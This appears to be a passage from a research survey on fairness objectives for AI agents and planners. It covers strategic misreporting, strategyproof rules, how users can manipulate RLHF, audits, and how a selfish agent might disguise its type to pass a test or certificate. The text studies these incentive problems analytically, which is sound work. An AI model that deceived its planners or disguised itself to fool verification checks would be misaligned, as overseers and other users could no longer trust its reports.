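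Suppose a planner divides 12 units of computing time between Ann's agent and Ben's. Each unit brings Ann a benefit of 1 and Ben a benefit of 2. A maximin planner gives Ann 8 units and Ben 4, so both have a benefit of 8. But the planner has to ask the agents how much benefit each unit brings. If Ann's agent is honest and Ben's claims a benefit of r per unit, Ben gets 12/(1 + r) units.

| Ben's claimed rate | Units for Ann | Units for Ben | Ann's benefit | Ben's true benefit |
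| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 (honest) | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.9 | 1.1 | 21.8 |

Because maximin favours even wasteful transfers to the worst-off, an agent that claims to make poor use of computing time gets more of it.

Ann's agent can lie too. If the planner accepts no claim below 0.5, both agents will claim 0.5 and get 6 units each. Ann's benefit is then 6 and Ben's is 12. The total is 18, higher than the 16 from honest reports, but Ann, whom the maximin objective should protect, is worse off.

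Giving the lowest benefit a large but limited weight also limits the gain from lying. With generalised Gini weights of 3/4 on the lower benefit and 1/4 on the higher, the planner still equalises benefits when the reports are honest. But if Ben's agent claims a rate below 1/3, the planner gives all the units to Ann, because each unit then adds more to the weighted total if it goes to her. Ben can therefore get at most about 9 units.

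The incentive to lie is different under other objectives. A planner that maximises the total gives everything to whoever claims the highest rate, so Ann's agent would claim 3. Under Nash welfare, such changes of scale don't affect the allocation, so each gets 6 units whatever rates they claim.

Nash welfare loses this protection when there are several goods. Suppose a planner divides one unit of processor time and one unit of storage. Ann would get a benefit of 2 from all the processor time and 1 from all the storage, while Ben values only processor time. With honest reports, Ann gets a quarter of the processor time and all the storage, for a benefit of 1.5. If she claims that storage is almost worthless to her, she still gets all of it, plus about half of the processor time, and her benefit rises to about 2.

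### Doing less

Equal division can also weaken the incentive to work. Suppose four participants produce output equal to the sum of their efforts and split it equally, and effort e gives a participant a disutility of e²/2. Each unit of effort adds 1 to output, and the marginal disutility is e, so the group does best when everyone chooses e = 1. But each participant gets only a quarter of the output it adds, so it chooses e = 1/4.

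| | Effort of each | Total output | Share of each | Cost to each | Net benefit of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best for the group | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best for each participant | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Unlike a lazy agent, which fails to learn useful work, each participant here is making its best choice.

The economist Bengt Holmström analysed this problem in 1982 under the name "moral hazard in teams". Each participant will choose the efficient effort only if it receives all the extra output it produces, but all four cannot receive this if their shares must add up to the total. Under one of Holmström's solutions, each participant gets 1 if output reaches 4, and otherwise an outsider keeps everything. Nobody then gains by slacking while the others work. However, if the others do nothing, a participant would have to spend 8 on effort to earn 1, so zero effort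 is also an equilibrium. The outsider also profits when the team fails.

The problem disappears if every agent truly values the group's total output minus everyone's effort costs. Each agent then counts both the full gain and the full cost of its effort, and chooses e = 1. An agent that valued only total output would keep working even when the cost of its effort exceeded the gain. A team reward that left out computing time could cause this.

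A maximin objective doesn't solve the problem, even if it includes effort costs. As with matched levels of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is an equilibrium for all agents to choose the same effort level, provided it is at least 1/4, because an agent that changes its effort alone lowers the minimum. This includes levels so high that everyone makes a loss.

A rule can instead make selfish participants share their costs as well as their output. Each then gets a quarter of what it adds and bears a quarter of its own effort cost, so e = 1 is again its best choice. For example, in the version of Cleanup where an agent loses a point for firing the cleaning beam, sharing rewards also shares that loss. But if the cost is computing time that only the agent's principal can see, the principal has to report it and gains by overstating it.

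Participants might also withdraw altogether. *Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated a voluntary scheme in which agents learn partly from one another's policies, and those that opted out earned less. Leaving would be more attractive if outsiders could benefit without contributing.

### Rules that make honesty the best choice

Some egalitarian rules are strategyproof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting its needs or preferences. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah (2018), in *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, designed one for a Californian school district that had to offer unused classrooms to charter schools. Each charter school reports how many classrooms it needs and which sites it would accept. It needs all its classrooms at one site, so an offer either meets its needs or is useless. The rule uses a lottery that maximizes the lowest chance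 any school has of a suitable offer, then the second-lowest, and so on.

For example, suppose a small site has one spare classroom and a large site has two.

| School | Classrooms needed | Acceptable sites | Chance under leximin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | Small | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1 | Either | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1 | Large | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 | Large | 1/2 |

Schools 3 and 4 can't share the large site, so each has a 1/2 chance of getting it. When School 3 gets it, School 2 takes the other classroom there and School 1 gets the small site. When School 4 gets it, Schools 1 and 2 draw lots for the small site. If School 2 claims that it can use only the small site in order to look needier, it always has to draw lots with School 1, and its chance of getting a place falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

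The economists Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin had already shown that leximin is strategyproof when every participant needs one item and every site has one. Kurokawa and colleagues extend the result to larger needs and sites. Their proof relies on the rule never offering a school something it says it can't use, so any suitable offer a school receives also counts as suitable according to its report. Suppose a school could improve its true chance of a suitable offer by lying. Its chance according to the reports would then also be higher than when it was honest. Since leximin had already raised the lowest chances as far as possible, this gain must have come from a school whose chance had been no higher than the liar's. That school would now have priority, and the rule would restore what it had lost, so the lie can't succeed.

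A group of schools can't lie in a way that benefits all its members either. But one school can sometimes lie to help another without hurting itself. In an example with nine schools, one school overstates its need by a classroom. Its own chance stays at 1/4, while a second school's chance rises from 1/2 to 5/8. A company that ran two agents under such a rule could therefore gain by having one of them lie for the other.

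Averaged over the lottery, the rule always fills at least a quarter as many classrooms as the best possible allocation. In simulations based on the district's data, it filled at least 98% as many on average.

Participants' preferences can also be more complex than yes or no. *Dominant Resource Fairness*, by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), divides several computing resources among users who need them in fixed proportions. A user's dominant share is the largest fraction it receives of any resource's total supply. The rule makes the smallest dominant share as large as possible.

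Suppose a cluster has 12 processors and 12 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ann's jobs needs 1 processor and 2 gigabytes, and each of Ben's needs 2 processors and 1 gigabyte. The rule lets each of them run four jobs. Ann gets two thirds of the memory, Ben gets two thirds of the processors, and nothing is left over. The following table counts fractions of a job.

| Ben's claim for each job | Processors for Ben | Memory for Ben | Jobs Ben can run |
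| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 processors, 1 GB (honest) | 8 | 4 GB | 4 |
| 2 processors, 2 GB | 6 | 6 GB | 3 |
| 3 processors, 1 GB | 8 | 2.7 GB | 2.7 |

No other lie helps Ben either. To run more than four jobs, he would need more processors and more memory than he gets by being honest. His dominant share would then be above two thirds, and so would Ann's, because the rule equalises dominant shares. Ann would therefore also get more of both resources, which is impossible because the honest allocation already uses all of them.

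The batch scheduler Kube-Batch applies the rule by always choosing the next task from the job with the smallest dominant share. But Bei (2022) notes in *Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* that the rule is known to perform poorly on total welfare.

Both rules meet a condition that Kurokawa and colleagues call optimal utilization, meaning a participant's reported benefit from what it receives is never less than its true benefit. The example with 12 units of computing time violates this condition because when Ben's agent claims a rate of 1, it receives 6 units and reports a benefit of 6, but Ben's true benefit is 12.

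Dominant Resource Fairness would make that lie useless, because it would give Ann and Ben 6 units each whatever rates they claimed. Scaling each agent's benefit by its own range would do the same. But Ann would then have a benefit of 6 and Ben 12, which is the inequality the maximin planner was meant to correct. To correct it, the planner needs to know the participants' true rates, which they have a reason to misreport.

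### Training one model on many people's feedback

This conflict also arises when many people's feedback shapes a single AI model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Pooling everyone's comparisons can leave a minority's preferences with little influence. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts people into groups with similar preferences and learns a separate reward model for each group. Every training step then updates the language model to improve its responses for the group it currently serves worst.

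The experiments tested this method on a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 playing the users and judging the responses. In one test, the max-min model beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other. With a single reward model and ten times as many users from the first group, the figures were 55.1% and 45.1%. Each evaluation used only 50 prompts. All the simulated users gave honest feedback, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with strategic users.

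Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a user can manipulate it. In their example, a model chooses between two responses.

| | Response A | Response B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First user's true benefit | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First user's claimed benefit | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second user's benefit | 0.5 | 0.375 |

With honest feedback, the max-min method chooses A. If the first user claims to get nothing from A, the method chooses B, so the first user gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.125. If the model can mix the two responses, the lie still raises the first user's average benefit to about 0.64.

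Maximising average benefit is no safer. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a single strategic user can then destroy almost all of the group's welfare. The user does this by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but distinguishes the response they slightly prefer.

Ruling out such lies completely can greatly reduce the total benefit to users. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k users, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible total benefit in the worst case. The proof uses the classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule without lotteries must always follow the same voter if three or more outcomes can win. Suppose ten users each have a favourite response that is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth almost 1 to everyone. Following one user, even one chosen by lottery, produces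 a total of about 1, while the compromise would produce almost 10.

They also propose an approximately strategyproof method, which estimates how much weight each user puts on each feature of a response and then trains the model on the median weights. If three users give brevity weights of −1, 1 and 2, the median is 1. If the third user claims a weight of 100 instead, the median stays at 1, while the average would jump from 0.67 to 33.3. With d features and n comparisons per user, the most a user can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The guarantee assumes that the model can adjust every feature independently and that each user's comparisons cover the full range of possible behaviour.

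Kleine Buening and colleagues also conclude that the method approaches the highest average benefit as users and comparisons increase. This requires the median weight to approach the average weight, which may not happen when preferences are lopsided. If nine users in ten give a feature a weight of −1 and the tenth gives it 20, the average is 1.1 but the median is −1, however many users there are. The method would then ignore the kind of minority that the max-min method is meant to protect.

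Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules that count only which response each person prefers, not how strongly. One such rule picks a person at random for each query and gives the response that person prefers. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because a person's report matters only when they are picked. More generally, they prove that a rule is strategyproof if it settles each query by a vote in which extra support for a response never makes that response less likely. Ordinary pooled RLHF approaches such a rule if people always choose the response they prefer. In practice people's choices are noisy, so someone can exaggerate a mild preference by choosing more consistently than they honestly would.

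These votes have the same weakness as the median. If a large majority mildly prefers one response and a few people strongly need the other, picking people at random will usually harm the few. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss from this rule has no upper limit. However, the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare on four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses.

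They also consider maximising total welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which can be as high as the maximin value. In the language-model data from 2,387 people, this guarantee protected those whom the other rules left worse off than they would have been with a model that chose at random. Average welfare fell as the minimum rose. But the guarantee depends on how well off people appear from their feedback, so people could again gain by exaggerating harm.

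These results establish what strategic users could do and how much strategyproof rules can reduce welfare, but not how often people manipulate deployed language models. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, and the data sets that Wojtowicz and colleagues use record people's choices, not what they would do if a lie could change a model in their favour.

### Payments and checks

If participants can pay one another, a planner that maximises the total can make honesty the best choice by charging each participant for the loss that its presence causes the others. These charges are called VCG payments, after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes proposals to apply them to language-model training. In the example with 12 units of computing time, Ben would get all the units, worth 24 to him, and pay 12, their value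 to Ann. If Ann's agent claimed a rate of 3 to win them, she would pay 24 for units worth 12 to her.

Payments can't make agents report honestly to the maximin planner as long as it divides the units to equalise reported benefits. If Ben's agent claims a rate of 1 instead of 2, Ben gets two more units. When his true rate is 2, those units are worth 4 to him, so the extra charge for claiming 1 must be at least 4 to deter the lie. But when his true rate is 1, the same units are worth only 2 to him, and that charge would lead his agent to claim 2 instead. No charge based only on the reports can make honesty the best choice in both cases.

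Nobody can check a subjective opinion directly, so other schemes pay people according to how their answers relate to other people's. This can reward careful feedback, but someone who cares enough about the final model may give up the money to influence it. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead uses known differences in model performance to estimate the quality of unvetted users' feedback, then filters and weights the feedback accordingly. This can catch careless users, but it could miss someone who answers honestly on most questions and lies only where it matters.

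Auditing works better when the planner can measure what participants report. For example, it could run Ben's jobs and see how much work they complete per unit of computing time. Suppose the planner checks 10% of reports, and a liar who is caught gets only the honest share and pays a fine. The fine must be at least 36, more than four times Ben's honest benefit, to deter him from claiming a rate of 1, which would gain him 4 if he weren't caught. More frequent checks allow smaller fines, which do less harm when an audit wrongly accuses an honest participant.

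Participants may also manipulate what the auditor measures. Ghodsi and colleagues report that one search company gave users dedicated machines only if they could guarantee high utilisation. Some users then added infinite loops to their code to raise utilisation without doing useful work.

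## Would a person choose to be represented by an egalitarian agent?

Besides misreporting, a principal can gain an advantage by choosing what kind of agent to send. Suppose two principals care only about their own payoffs, and each sends either a selfish agent or a maximin agent. The agents can see each other's type before they play. The table shows the principals' payoffs, assuming that two maximin agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two selfish agents play the coin-tossing equilibrium in Chicken.

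| Agents sent | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both maximin | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| One maximin, one selfish | 1, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Both selfish | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a principal loses nothing by sending a maximin agent. Against a selfish partner, it does as well as a selfish agent would, and it gets a payoff of 3 if the other principal also sends a maximin agent. A team-reward agent is a worse choice because a selfish agent can exploit it.

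In Chicken, a principal does better by sending a selfish agent, whichever agent the other principal sends. The principal gets 4 instead of 3 against a maximin agent, and 2 instead of 1 against a selfish one. The choice of agent is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both principals send selfish agents and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both sent maximin agents.

That result depends on how selfish agents treat each other. If two selfish agents always crashed and each got 0, a principal facing a selfish agent would rather send a maximin agent and get 1. Choosing an agent would then itself be a game of Chicken.

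A conditional agent, which cooperates with any agent that visibly follows the same rule and defects against all others, does better. Two conditional agents get 3 each in both games. In Chicken, a selfish agent that recognises the rule will yield, which leaves it with 1 and the conditional agent with 4. A principal then does better with a conditional agent than with a selfish one, whatever the other principal sends. But the advantage comes from a threat to crash, not from concern for the worst-off. When a conditional agent meets a selfish one, the lowest payoff is still 1, but it now goes to the selfish agent's principal.

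### Sending an agent as a commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of action. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he gives the example of sending an agent with instructions that are hard to change, so the other side must accept the agent's terms or get nothing. This works only if the other side knows about the instructions before it commits. It also fails if both sides do it. For example, two agents with fixed orders to defect in Chicken get 0 each.

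Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied companies whose owners decide how to reward their managers. When the companies compete by choosing quantities, each owner rewards the manager for production beyond what it adds to profit. A simplified example shows why. Two companies have no production costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each manager maximises profit plus any per-unit bonus the owner offers. The profits below exclude the managers' pay.

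| Bonus per unit | Output of each company | Price | Profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4, 4 | 4 | 16, 16 |
| 3 at the first company only | 6, 3 | 3 | 18, 9 |
| 2.4 at both | 4.8, 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.5, 11.5 |

If one company offers its manager a bonus, that manager produces more and the rival manager produces less, much as a selfish player yields to a committed defector in Chicken. When both owners choose their best bonus, both earn less than they would without bonuses.

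Fershtman and Judd found the opposite distortion when companies with different products compete on price. Owners then pay managers less for a sale than it adds to profit, which makes the managers less aggressive. A less aggressive agent can therefore serve a selfish principal well if the rival responds by becoming less aggressive too.

Commitment can also support cooperation. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show that if everyone knows the agents' contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium of the game between principals. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In Chicken, this includes mutual cooperation but also the outcome where one principal gets 4 and the other gets 1, so visible commitments can prevent waste without making the result fair.

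### When principals can hide or fake an agent's type

Suppose instead that agents can't see each other's type, and that a fraction m of them are maximin agents that cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a maximin agent averages 3m. A selfish agent averages 5m + (1 − m) = 1 + 4m, which is always more, so principals who copy whichever type earns most will switch to selfish agents. Once m falls below 1/4, maximin agents stop cooperating too, so everyone defects and gets 1.

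In Chicken, hiding types helps maximin agents because selfish agents can't single them out. If maximin agents make up less than half the population, the selfish agents cooperate just often enough to bring overall cooperation up to one half, and both types average 2. A maximin agent whose type is visible would get only 1 from each selfish partner, so its principal has reason to keep its type private.

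Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, analyse a more general model in which agents meet at random, act on their preferences, and become more or less common depending on their actual payoffs. If agents can see one another's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, because otherwise agents that recognise and cooperate with their own kind could spread. If they can't, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which rules out mutual cooperation in both payoff tables. Even when preferences are visible, selfish agents would displace maximin agents in Chicken.

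Partial visibility is the more realistic case. Dekel and colleagues found that a signal that fully reveals a partner's preferences can undermine an inefficient equilibrium even if agents rarely receive it. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) shows that an almost uninformative signal has no such effect, however often agents receive it. Suppose 1% of agents are maximin agents, and a test classifies agents correctly 99% of the time. An agent the test identifies as maximin has a 50% chance of being one, which is enough for another maximin agent to risk cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the test is right only 60% of the time, the chance is 1.5%, and maximin agents will keep defecting.

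Principals may also try to fool the test. If a selfish agent passes for a maximin agent with probability f, it averages 1 + 4f against a real one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while an honest maximin agent gets 3. The selfish agent therefore does better only if it passes more than half the time. The test has to be more reliable when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is higher. If that payoff were 21 instead of 5, the selfish agent would do better whenever it passed more than one time in ten.

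### Why principals need both alignment and cooperation

A principal needs an agent that pursues the right goals and can also work with other people's agents. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, separate these requirements. A delegation game has one set of payoffs for the agents, which choose the actions, and another for the principals, who live with the results. Four measures, each between 0 and 1, describe it:

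- Individual alignment is how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's.
- Individual capability is how close an agent comes to its best reply, starting from its worst.
- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another.
- Collective capability is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the highest possible average payoff the agents manage to close.

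If the agents always choose their best replies, the main theorem limits the principals' loss as follows:

loss ≤ (4K/n) Σᵢ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r(1 − CC)(w* − w₀) + R.

The loss is the highest average payoff the n principals could get minus the average payoff they do get. IAᵢ is the alignment of agent i with its principal, m̂ᵢ is the strength of that principal's preferences, and K is a constant. CC is collective capability, w* is the agents' highest possible average payoff, and w₀ is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs to the principals' scale.

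Two selfish agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma are perfectly aligned with selfish principals, so the first term is zero. If both defect, CC is 0 and the second term is 3 − 1 = 2, which is the principals' average loss. Better alignment with their own principals can't help these agents. Conversely, two car agents could coordinate perfectly to avoid congestion and still take both passengers on routes they dislike.

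The last term, R, depends on whether the agents' rewards give the principals the right relative weights. It disappears if they do, or if all the agents have identical preferences. Otherwise, agents that score 1 on individual alignment and on both kinds of capability may still favour one principal, for example because that principal's agent has rewards on a scale ten times as large. The outcome is then Pareto-optimal for the principals but need not have the highest average.

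Sourbut and colleagues judge cooperation by the average payoff, which can favour a different outcome from maximin. In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a coastal road. If both take the motorway, each gets 3. If they split up, one gets 6 and the other 2, so the average rises from 3 to 4 but the lowest payoff falls from 3 to 2. Splitting up also raises the lowest return only if the cars take turns on the motorway.

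Alignment is also a poor guide to which agent a principal should send. With the settings used in the experiments, a selfish principal in the Prisoner's Dilemma has an alignment of 1 with a selfish agent, about 0.45 with a team-reward agent and about 0.33 with a maximin agent. Yet the maximin agent is the best of the three to send when types are visible, because it can change what the other agent does. The alignment measure leaves out this effect because it compares only preferences over outcomes.

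### Whose idea of fairness?

Even principals who all want fair agents may disagree about what is fair. Suppose Ann and Ben again have 12 units of computing time to divide. Each unit brings Ann a benefit of 1 and Ben a benefit of 2, but Ben can now use at most 8 units. If they don't agree, neither gets anything. Bargaining theory has several solutions to such problems.

| Solution | What it does | Ann's benefit | Ben's benefit |
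| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | Maximises the total | 4 | 16 |
| Nash | Maximises the product of the gains | 6 | 12 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gives each the same fraction of their largest possible gain | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Egalitarian | Maximises the smaller gain | 8 | 8 |

Ann can gain at most 12 and Ben at most 16. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 60% of that maximum, so Ann gets 7.2 and Ben gets 9.6. If Ben could use all 12 units, he would get 12. The limit of 8 units therefore lowers his benefit by 2.4, although he doesn't reach it in either case. Removing such unused options doesn't change the Nash solution, and neither it nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on the units in which each person measures benefit. The egalitarian solution does depend on those units, but it guarantees that nobody loses when more becomes available to share, whereas someone can lose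 under the Nash solution.

Each of the four solutions rests on a serious principle, but Ann does best under the egalitarian one and Ben under the utilitarian one. Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, neither would know which solution was better for them. In practice, both know their position when they choose an agent, so each can pick the principle that benefits them most.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when separately trained agents follow different principles. In their simplest game, two players get 4 and 1 if both choose one option, 2 each if both choose the other, and nothing if their choices differ. An agent that maximises the total chooses the first option and an egalitarian agent chooses the second, so both get 0. Each would have got more if both had followed the same principle, whichever it was.

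In a larger game, two agents collect coins on a grid. They can collect shared coins only by acting together, and these coins benefit one agent more than the other. An agent can take the other kind of coin alone if it has the agent's colour. Always collecting the shared coins gives the highest total, but under a norm that also gives weight to equality, the disadvantaged agent can sometimes take a coin for itself. The agents used a form of tit-for-tat based on Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, so they punished partners that seemed to defect. In the table, 1 is the best possible score under either norm and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate.

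| First agent's norm | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with different norms did very badly in one arrangement (0.12), but the difference did no harm when they swapped norms (0.92). They probably clash when each agent has the norm that favours it. The disadvantaged agent, which values equality, takes a coin as fair compensation, and its partner, which cares only about the total, punishes this as defection. When the norms are swapped, each agent is willing to accept less than the other offers. Self-interested principals would each choose the norm that favours their own agent, which produces the arrangement that fails.

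The agents labelled "either" could follow both norms. When one of them noticed that its partner was following a different norm, it chose again at random between the two instead of punishing the partner. This flexibility raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent had it. But a flexible agent paired with an inflexible one ends up following the inflexible agent's norm, and Stastny and colleagues conclude that agents can't be fully open to other norms without also being exploitable.

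Their simplest game shows how this affects the principals. Suppose two flexible agents settle on each outcome half the time.

| | Second agent is flexible | Second agent insists on (2, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First agent insists on (4, 1) | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal does better with an insistent agent unless the other's agent is also insistent, in which case a flexible one is better. This is another game of Chicken, now over which of two defensible ideas of fairness to use.

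### Loyalty and its limits

So far the principals have cared only about their own payoffs, but real people often care about others too. A principal with the average inequity aversion that Nunnari and Pozzi found would gain almost nothing from exploiting a cooperator in Chicken. An agent that maximized only their payoff would be slightly misaligned with them.

There is still a strong case for an agent loyal to its user. The user relies on it, often without being able to check its decisions, and the other side usually has its own agent. Suppose Ann's agent gives up a slot at the shared car charger because a neighbour's battery is emptier. Ann may not have told it that she has to drive to hospital in the morning. If she wants to be generous, she can tell it to be. An agent that gives away her slots on its own initiative takes that decision from her, and if it does so secretly, she won't know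 she has a reason to switch to another agent.

But loyalty doesn't justify everything that helps a user. Ann's agent could reserve every slot for the week and cancel most of them at the last minute. Ann would gain a little convenience, and her neighbours, who never agreed to her choice of agent, would lose the use of the charger. Gabriel and Keeling argue that an AI system should be able to justify its conduct to everyone it affects, which here includes the neighbours. Similarly, a defence lawyer argues only the client's side, without aiming for the outcome fairest to everyone, but still may not invent evidence.

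An agent could likewise serve its user wholeheartedly within limits, such as not deceiving others, not hoarding shared resources and keeping agreements. This is much less demanding than a maximin objective because the agent doesn't have to know how well off everyone is. Its user can also learn the limits in advance. But these limits don't settle how to divide a benefit when every division is honest and lawful, as with Ann and Ben's computing time.

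Concern for the other agents in a game can also harm people outside it. In the example with two companies, the managers could each restrict output to 3. The price would rise to 6 and each company would earn 18, so restraint would raise both the total and the lowest profit. But customers would pay a price 50% higher than they would without any bonuses. A maximin objective that covered only the two companies would select this cartel.

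### Binding contracts

In Chicken, both principals would accept a limit on their own agent if the other's agent had to observe the same limit. A contract is one way to arrange this. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a stage before the game in which one agent proposes payments that depend on what the agents do. If all the agents accept, the payments become part of their rewards, but each agent is still free to choose its actions.

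Suppose a defector has to transfer 2.5 to its partner, with the transfers cancelling out if both defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that defects against a cooperator then gets 2.5 instead of 5, and the cooperator gets 2.5 instead of 0, so cooperation becomes the dominant strategy. Because both players cooperate, neither has to transfer anything, whereas reward sharing can require transfers all the time. Voluntary gifts after the game wouldn't have this effect, since a selfish player has no reason to give once its partner has cooperated.

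Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward if one agent proposes the contract, all agents can fully observe the game, and the range of possible contracts is large enough. In such an equilibrium, agents never rely on threats they would have no incentive to carry out. But the contract may include a payment for signing, which the proposer can use to take the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would get 1 without a contract, and the best total is 6. With a contract, the proposer gets 5 and the other player still gets 1, so the total triples without raising the lowest payoff.

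Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this. An agent may propose a contract mainly to strengthen its position for the next round of bargaining, and the total can fall short of the maximum. One suggested remedy is to limit the size of payments, which would protect the weaker side but might reduce the total.

They tested simple contracts with two, four and eight agents in five games. In Cleanup, agents could agree to give a partner up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste the partner removed. In Harvest, an agent that ate an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby had to give the rest of the group up to 10 points. Standard learning worked well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but became unreliable in larger groups in Cleanup and Harvest, probably because agents judged contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Their method, MOCA, first trains the agents under randomly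 chosen contracts, then lets them learn which to propose and accept.

Groups using MOCA earned more total reward than groups of selfish agents in every game that was a real dilemma. In Cleanup, Harvest and a traffic game, they also did at least as well as a single learner controlling all the agents, except in two-agent Harvest. There, selfish agents did best because the map was large enough for them to avoid each other. These comparisons use total reward, so they don't measure how evenly the agents shared the gains.

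The traffic game shows a deeper problem with relying on contracts. An ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, while the cars in front lose only 1, and the ambulance can pay them to let it pass. This is efficient, but it rewards drivers for not obstructing an emergency. The terms of a contract depend on what each side could do without one, so an agent that can cause more harm can demand more for holding back.

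### Verified agents and common rules

A law that requires cars to give way removes this bargaining power, because drivers may no longer block the ambulance. Regulating the choice of agents can do the same. If both principals in Chicken have to send maximin agents, each gets 3 instead of the 2 they get with selfish agents. Both therefore have reason to support the rule, even though each would like to be exempt.

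Enforcement could rely on certificates that show which rules an agent follows. The certificate has to cover the agent in use, including any private instructions from its principal, not just the version an inspector tested. Fines can make up for imperfect checks. If a selfish agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma fools its partner 75% of the time, it scores an average of 4 against a maximin agent, compared with 3 for honesty. A fine of more than 4 whenever the disguise fails would remove the advantage.

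Even an accurate certificate that an agent always yields in Chicken invites others to exploit it. A certificate that the agent cooperates only with agents under the same rule gives others a reason to adopt that rule, so conditional commitments suit a voluntary scheme better. A maximin requirement works in Chicken only if it covers nearly everyone, and an agent outside the regulator's reach could still exploit those that comply.

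A common standard can also settle which idea of fairness applies. In Stastny and colleagues' simplest game, both principals do better by agreeing on either norm than by clashing, although they would lobby for different ones. The companies that make the agents shouldn't be the only ones to choose the standard, since the one that suits them best could amount to a cartel at their customers' expense.

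## How do language-model agents treat fairness when their users' interests conflict?

Many of the agents that people now use to bargain or share resources are language models. These agents may split things evenly out of habit, follow a principle in their instructions, or reach a fair result because the rules of the interaction allow little else. Equal shares alone therefore don't show that any agent was trying to help the worst-off. The most direct test of an egalitarian objective would give each agent a different user, instruct all the agents to raise the lowest return, and measure that return. None of the experiments below does all of this, and several measure only the total return.

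### Equal shares by default

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, two copies of Gemini Pro repeatedly chose quantities in a market. Each unit was worth 15 to an agent, and the price per unit equalled the total quantity they chose. Selfish players would each choose 5 and earn 25 per round. Both agents started at 5, but one cut its quantity and the other followed. By the fifth round, each chose 3.75 and earned about 28.

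The agents' written reasoning often appealed to fairness, but they equalised their choices rather than their returns. When one agent valued a unit slightly more than the other did, both still chose the same quantity. When the difference was large, they abruptly switched to selfish best replies. The paper gives no figures for where the switch occurs. Even before the switch, a maximin objective would not require equal choices. If a unit is worth 15 to one agent and 12 to the other, and both choose 3.75, they earn about 28 and 17. Raising the lower return would mean letting the second agent take more.

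The prompts probably account for some of this cooperation. In a related bidding game, agents reached the selfish equilibrium when prompted only to seek the best immediate payoff. They cooperated when told that everyone would gain from lower bids and advised to match low bids and punish high ones.

Equal returns can also be misleading when copies of the same model play each other. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with five models. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector received 0 and its partner 10. Players that make the same choice get the same penalty, so equality was high both among pairs that mostly cooperated and among pairs that mostly defected. It was lowest among the pairs between these extremes, where one player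 exploited the other. The worse-off player's return distinguishes the two kinds of equal pair, because the penalty is three times as large under mutual defection as under mutual cooperation.

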